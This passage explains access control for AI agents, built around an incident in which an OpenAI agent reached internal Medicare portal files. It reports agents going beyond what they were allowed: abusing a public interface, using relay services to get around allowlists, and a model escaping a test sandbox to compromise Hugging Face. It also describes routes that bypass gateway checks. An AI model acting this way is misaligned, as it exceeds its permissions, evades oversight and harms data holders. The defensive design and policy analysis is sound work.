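Transfer law would not apply well even if the files left Australia. Program files and aggregate statistics normally don't identify anyone, and Services Australia did not choose to make the internal files available. A lawyer would more likely treat the incident as a security breach. But if the server had also held patient records, the agent might have sent Australians' health data abroad without anyone deciding to export it.

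### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal. |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia. |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security agency. |
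| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach. |

The date of that first request comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on a website that tracks AI incidents. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

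The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the response. The resulting report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government's own procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and were poorly suited to identifying an incident of this kind.

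### What followed in law

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports recommendations that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time and explore protections for developers who report incidents and near misses. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether it would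 have broken the proposed laws.

These proposals put duties on the company that develops the model, whereas transfer law mainly puts them on the exporter. One proposed duty is to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, which would cover internal tests like this one.

### Routes that a gateway does not check

To achieve complete mediation, with no access bypassing the enforcement point, Surapani and colleagues treat each tool call as the moment to check an agent's authority. The system then does not rely on a broad credential issued at the start of a task. A gateway can do this well with narrow tools, but it has much less to work with if the agent also has a browser or can run its own programs:

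| Route | What the gateway receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | A name and arguments that determine the result | Little, if the tool works as described |
| Browser | A web address, clicks and typed text | What the website does with that text |
| Shell | A command | Other programs that the command starts |
| Code written by the agent | The code, or just an instruction to run a file | Connections the program opens while running |

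Suppose the Dutch retailer's agent is allowed to run code to draw charts. The gateway approves one call, and the program then contacts 50 websites, none of which appears in the gateway's log. To check or block those connections, the retailer has to control the program's network or operating system.

If the Medicare portal's server carried out the agent's instructions, the server itself was reading the files. A policy protecting those files would have received a request from the portal's own software in Australia and would probably have allowed it. Every attribute in the request could have been accurate, but the attributes would have described the server instead of the agent. Security engineers call such a server a *confused deputy*, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

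### Which side could have applied a transfer rule

Applying a rule based on jurisdiction requires facts about both the recipient and the data. OpenAI and Services Australia each had access to only some of those facts.

| Attribute | OpenAI's enforcement point | The portal's enforcement point |
|---|---|---|
| Company running the agent | Known | Unknown unless the agent identifies itself |
| Country where the model runs | Known | Unknown |
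| Task | Known | Unknown |
| Country where the data is stored | Often a guess from the web address | Known |
| Category of the data | Often unknown until the data arrives | Known if someone has labelled it |
| Whether the file is public | Often unknown | Known |

The portal could detect a session and a network address. The address might belong to a cloud server or a relay, so it would not reliably show where the model ran. An ordinary web session also need not reveal that an agent is using it.

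The portal is the more natural place for a transfer rule, because its owner knows what the data is and decides who may have it. But checking the requester's country would have made little difference here. The published statistics were open to researchers, and a rule against foreign visitors would mostly have kept out legitimate ones. The internal files should have been closed to outsiders in every country. Access mediation failed, and a jurisdictional rule can't work without it.

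OpenAI could have applied a rule before any request left its network, such as refusing all live access to government systems. The rule would only have had to check each request's destination, but it would also have kept the agent from looking up the answer on the official website.

### Limiting where an agent can connect

OpenAI says it has since added network restrictions, more monitoring and controls to block live internet access. A network restriction can cover browsers, shells and other programs because it applies to connections regardless of which software opens them. But a list of permitted destinations might well have included the portal, which published the kind of figures the agent needed. The list would then also have allowed the requests that abused the public interface, because they went to the same website as the ordinary ones.

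The agents reached the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's data through third-party browsing and download services, so a rule that blocked only the institute's own address would have missed those requests. A list of permitted destinations has to exclude general-purpose relays, or agents can use them to reach sites that are not on the list.

The agent must also be unable to change the limit. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore's note *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company should therefore enforce network limits on equipment separate from the machine that runs the agent's code.

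These limits suit the retailer better than they suited OpenAI. A research agent needs many websites that nobody can list in advance, but the retailer knows which few companies may receive its customers' records. It can let the machine that handles those records contact only the approved model provider and the subsidiary. The list of allowed destinations should name those companies' specific services, since a country's network addresses include many recipients to whom the retailer has no legal ground to send records. The retailer also needs content checks, because an approved destination can still receive the wrong records.

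For research tasks, an operator could give the agent saved copies of public data sets instead of a live connection. The Australian government has made this easier for Medicare statistics. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026), the responsible minister asked for the old portal's data to move to data.gov.au, the government's current open data platform.

### Credentials tied to one task

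The exposed key in Victoria is what Surapani and colleagues call a bearer secret. Anyone who holds it can use it, and the server can't distinguish the intended user from an agent that came across it. An ABAC policy that accepted the key would have found no attribute missing and returned Permit.

Surapani and colleagues recommend *just-in-time* credentials, which a system issues only when a particular action needs them. The agent's software first proves its identity, but this alone gives it no access to data. The system then checks the user, the policy and the proposed call, and issues a credential for that action alone. A credential can also require its holder to prove possession of a secret key, so a copied credential is useless without the key.

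For the retailer, this could be a short-lived database login of the kind OpenKedge creates, with the analyst's name and the approved recipients attached. It would limit what an agent could do with a credential it found, and the log would record a person and a task for each access. It would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, because the agent needed no account there. A narrow credential also does not guarantee that an agent will use it for a proper purpose. Surapani and colleagues point out that common permissions such as "read files" do not record the task, the permitted recipients or the relevant documents.

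### Telling the data holder that an agent is calling

An agent could give the data holder a signed statement of who operates it, which person or process authorised it, what it may do and until when. If the statement also listed the countries where the agent's model may run, it would supply most of the recipient's half of the attribute table. It could also include a security contact, so that the data holder could ask the operator about odd requests the same day.

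Surapani and colleagues describe several unsolved problems with such statements between organisations:

- The data holder has to decide whose signature to trust.
- A cancelled permission may take time to reach every organisation that relies on it.
- One company's description of a task may not match another's categories of access.
- A full statement reveals details about the user that the data holder may not need.

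An agent can also omit the statement and visit a public website as an ordinary user. So can a *shadow agent*, one that an employee has set up without registering it. Requiring agents to identify themselves therefore works best where every visitor has to sign in and the data holder refuses anyone whose statement is missing. Data restricted by transfer law usually requires a sign-in already, but public statistics portals generally don't.

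### Permissions passed between agents

An agent's identity becomes harder to interpret when it hands work to another agent. The main agent may summarise the user's request, pass on part of the summary and let the second agent call a tool under its own service account. The data holder then sees a valid account but can't see who the analyst is or what limits applied to the original task. Surapani and colleagues use the term *authority drift* when the permission used at the end of the chain is broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than the one given at the start.

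The remedy is to narrow the permission at each step. If $P_1$ is what the analyst may do, $P_2$ what the main agent may do and $P_3$ what its helper may do, then

$$P_3 \subseteq P_2 \subseteq P_1$$

Suppose the retailer's main agent is allowed to read June's returns and the shoe manufacturer's website. It asks a browsing agent whether the manufacturer has announced a fault. The browsing agent should get permission to read those web pages, but not to read the returns or submit forms. If the main agent shares its own token, the browsing agent can read the customer records too.

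*Macaroons*, a kind of access token, allow this narrowing without a new request to the issuer. Each holder can add conditions, such as a task number, an expiry time or a permitted recipient, but cannot remove earlier ones. The service that receives the token must understand every condition. If the retailer adds "EEA only" and the service can't check it, it should refuse the request.

Even a correctly narrowed token does not control what the main agent passes to the browsing agent. If the main agent includes a customer's complaint in its instructions, the browsing agent's model receives the complaint before that agent calls any tool, so the retailer has to check the handover as a separate disclosure.

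Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let someone contest it afterwards. Because their review is narrative, it cannot establish how common such controls are in unpublished systems. The two main gaps they identify are enforcement while the agent is running and limits on *aggregation*, meaning what an agent can learn or do by combining individually permitted actions. Narrower tokens do not close the aggregation gap, because two helpers with separate, lawful permissions can still return their results to the same main agent.
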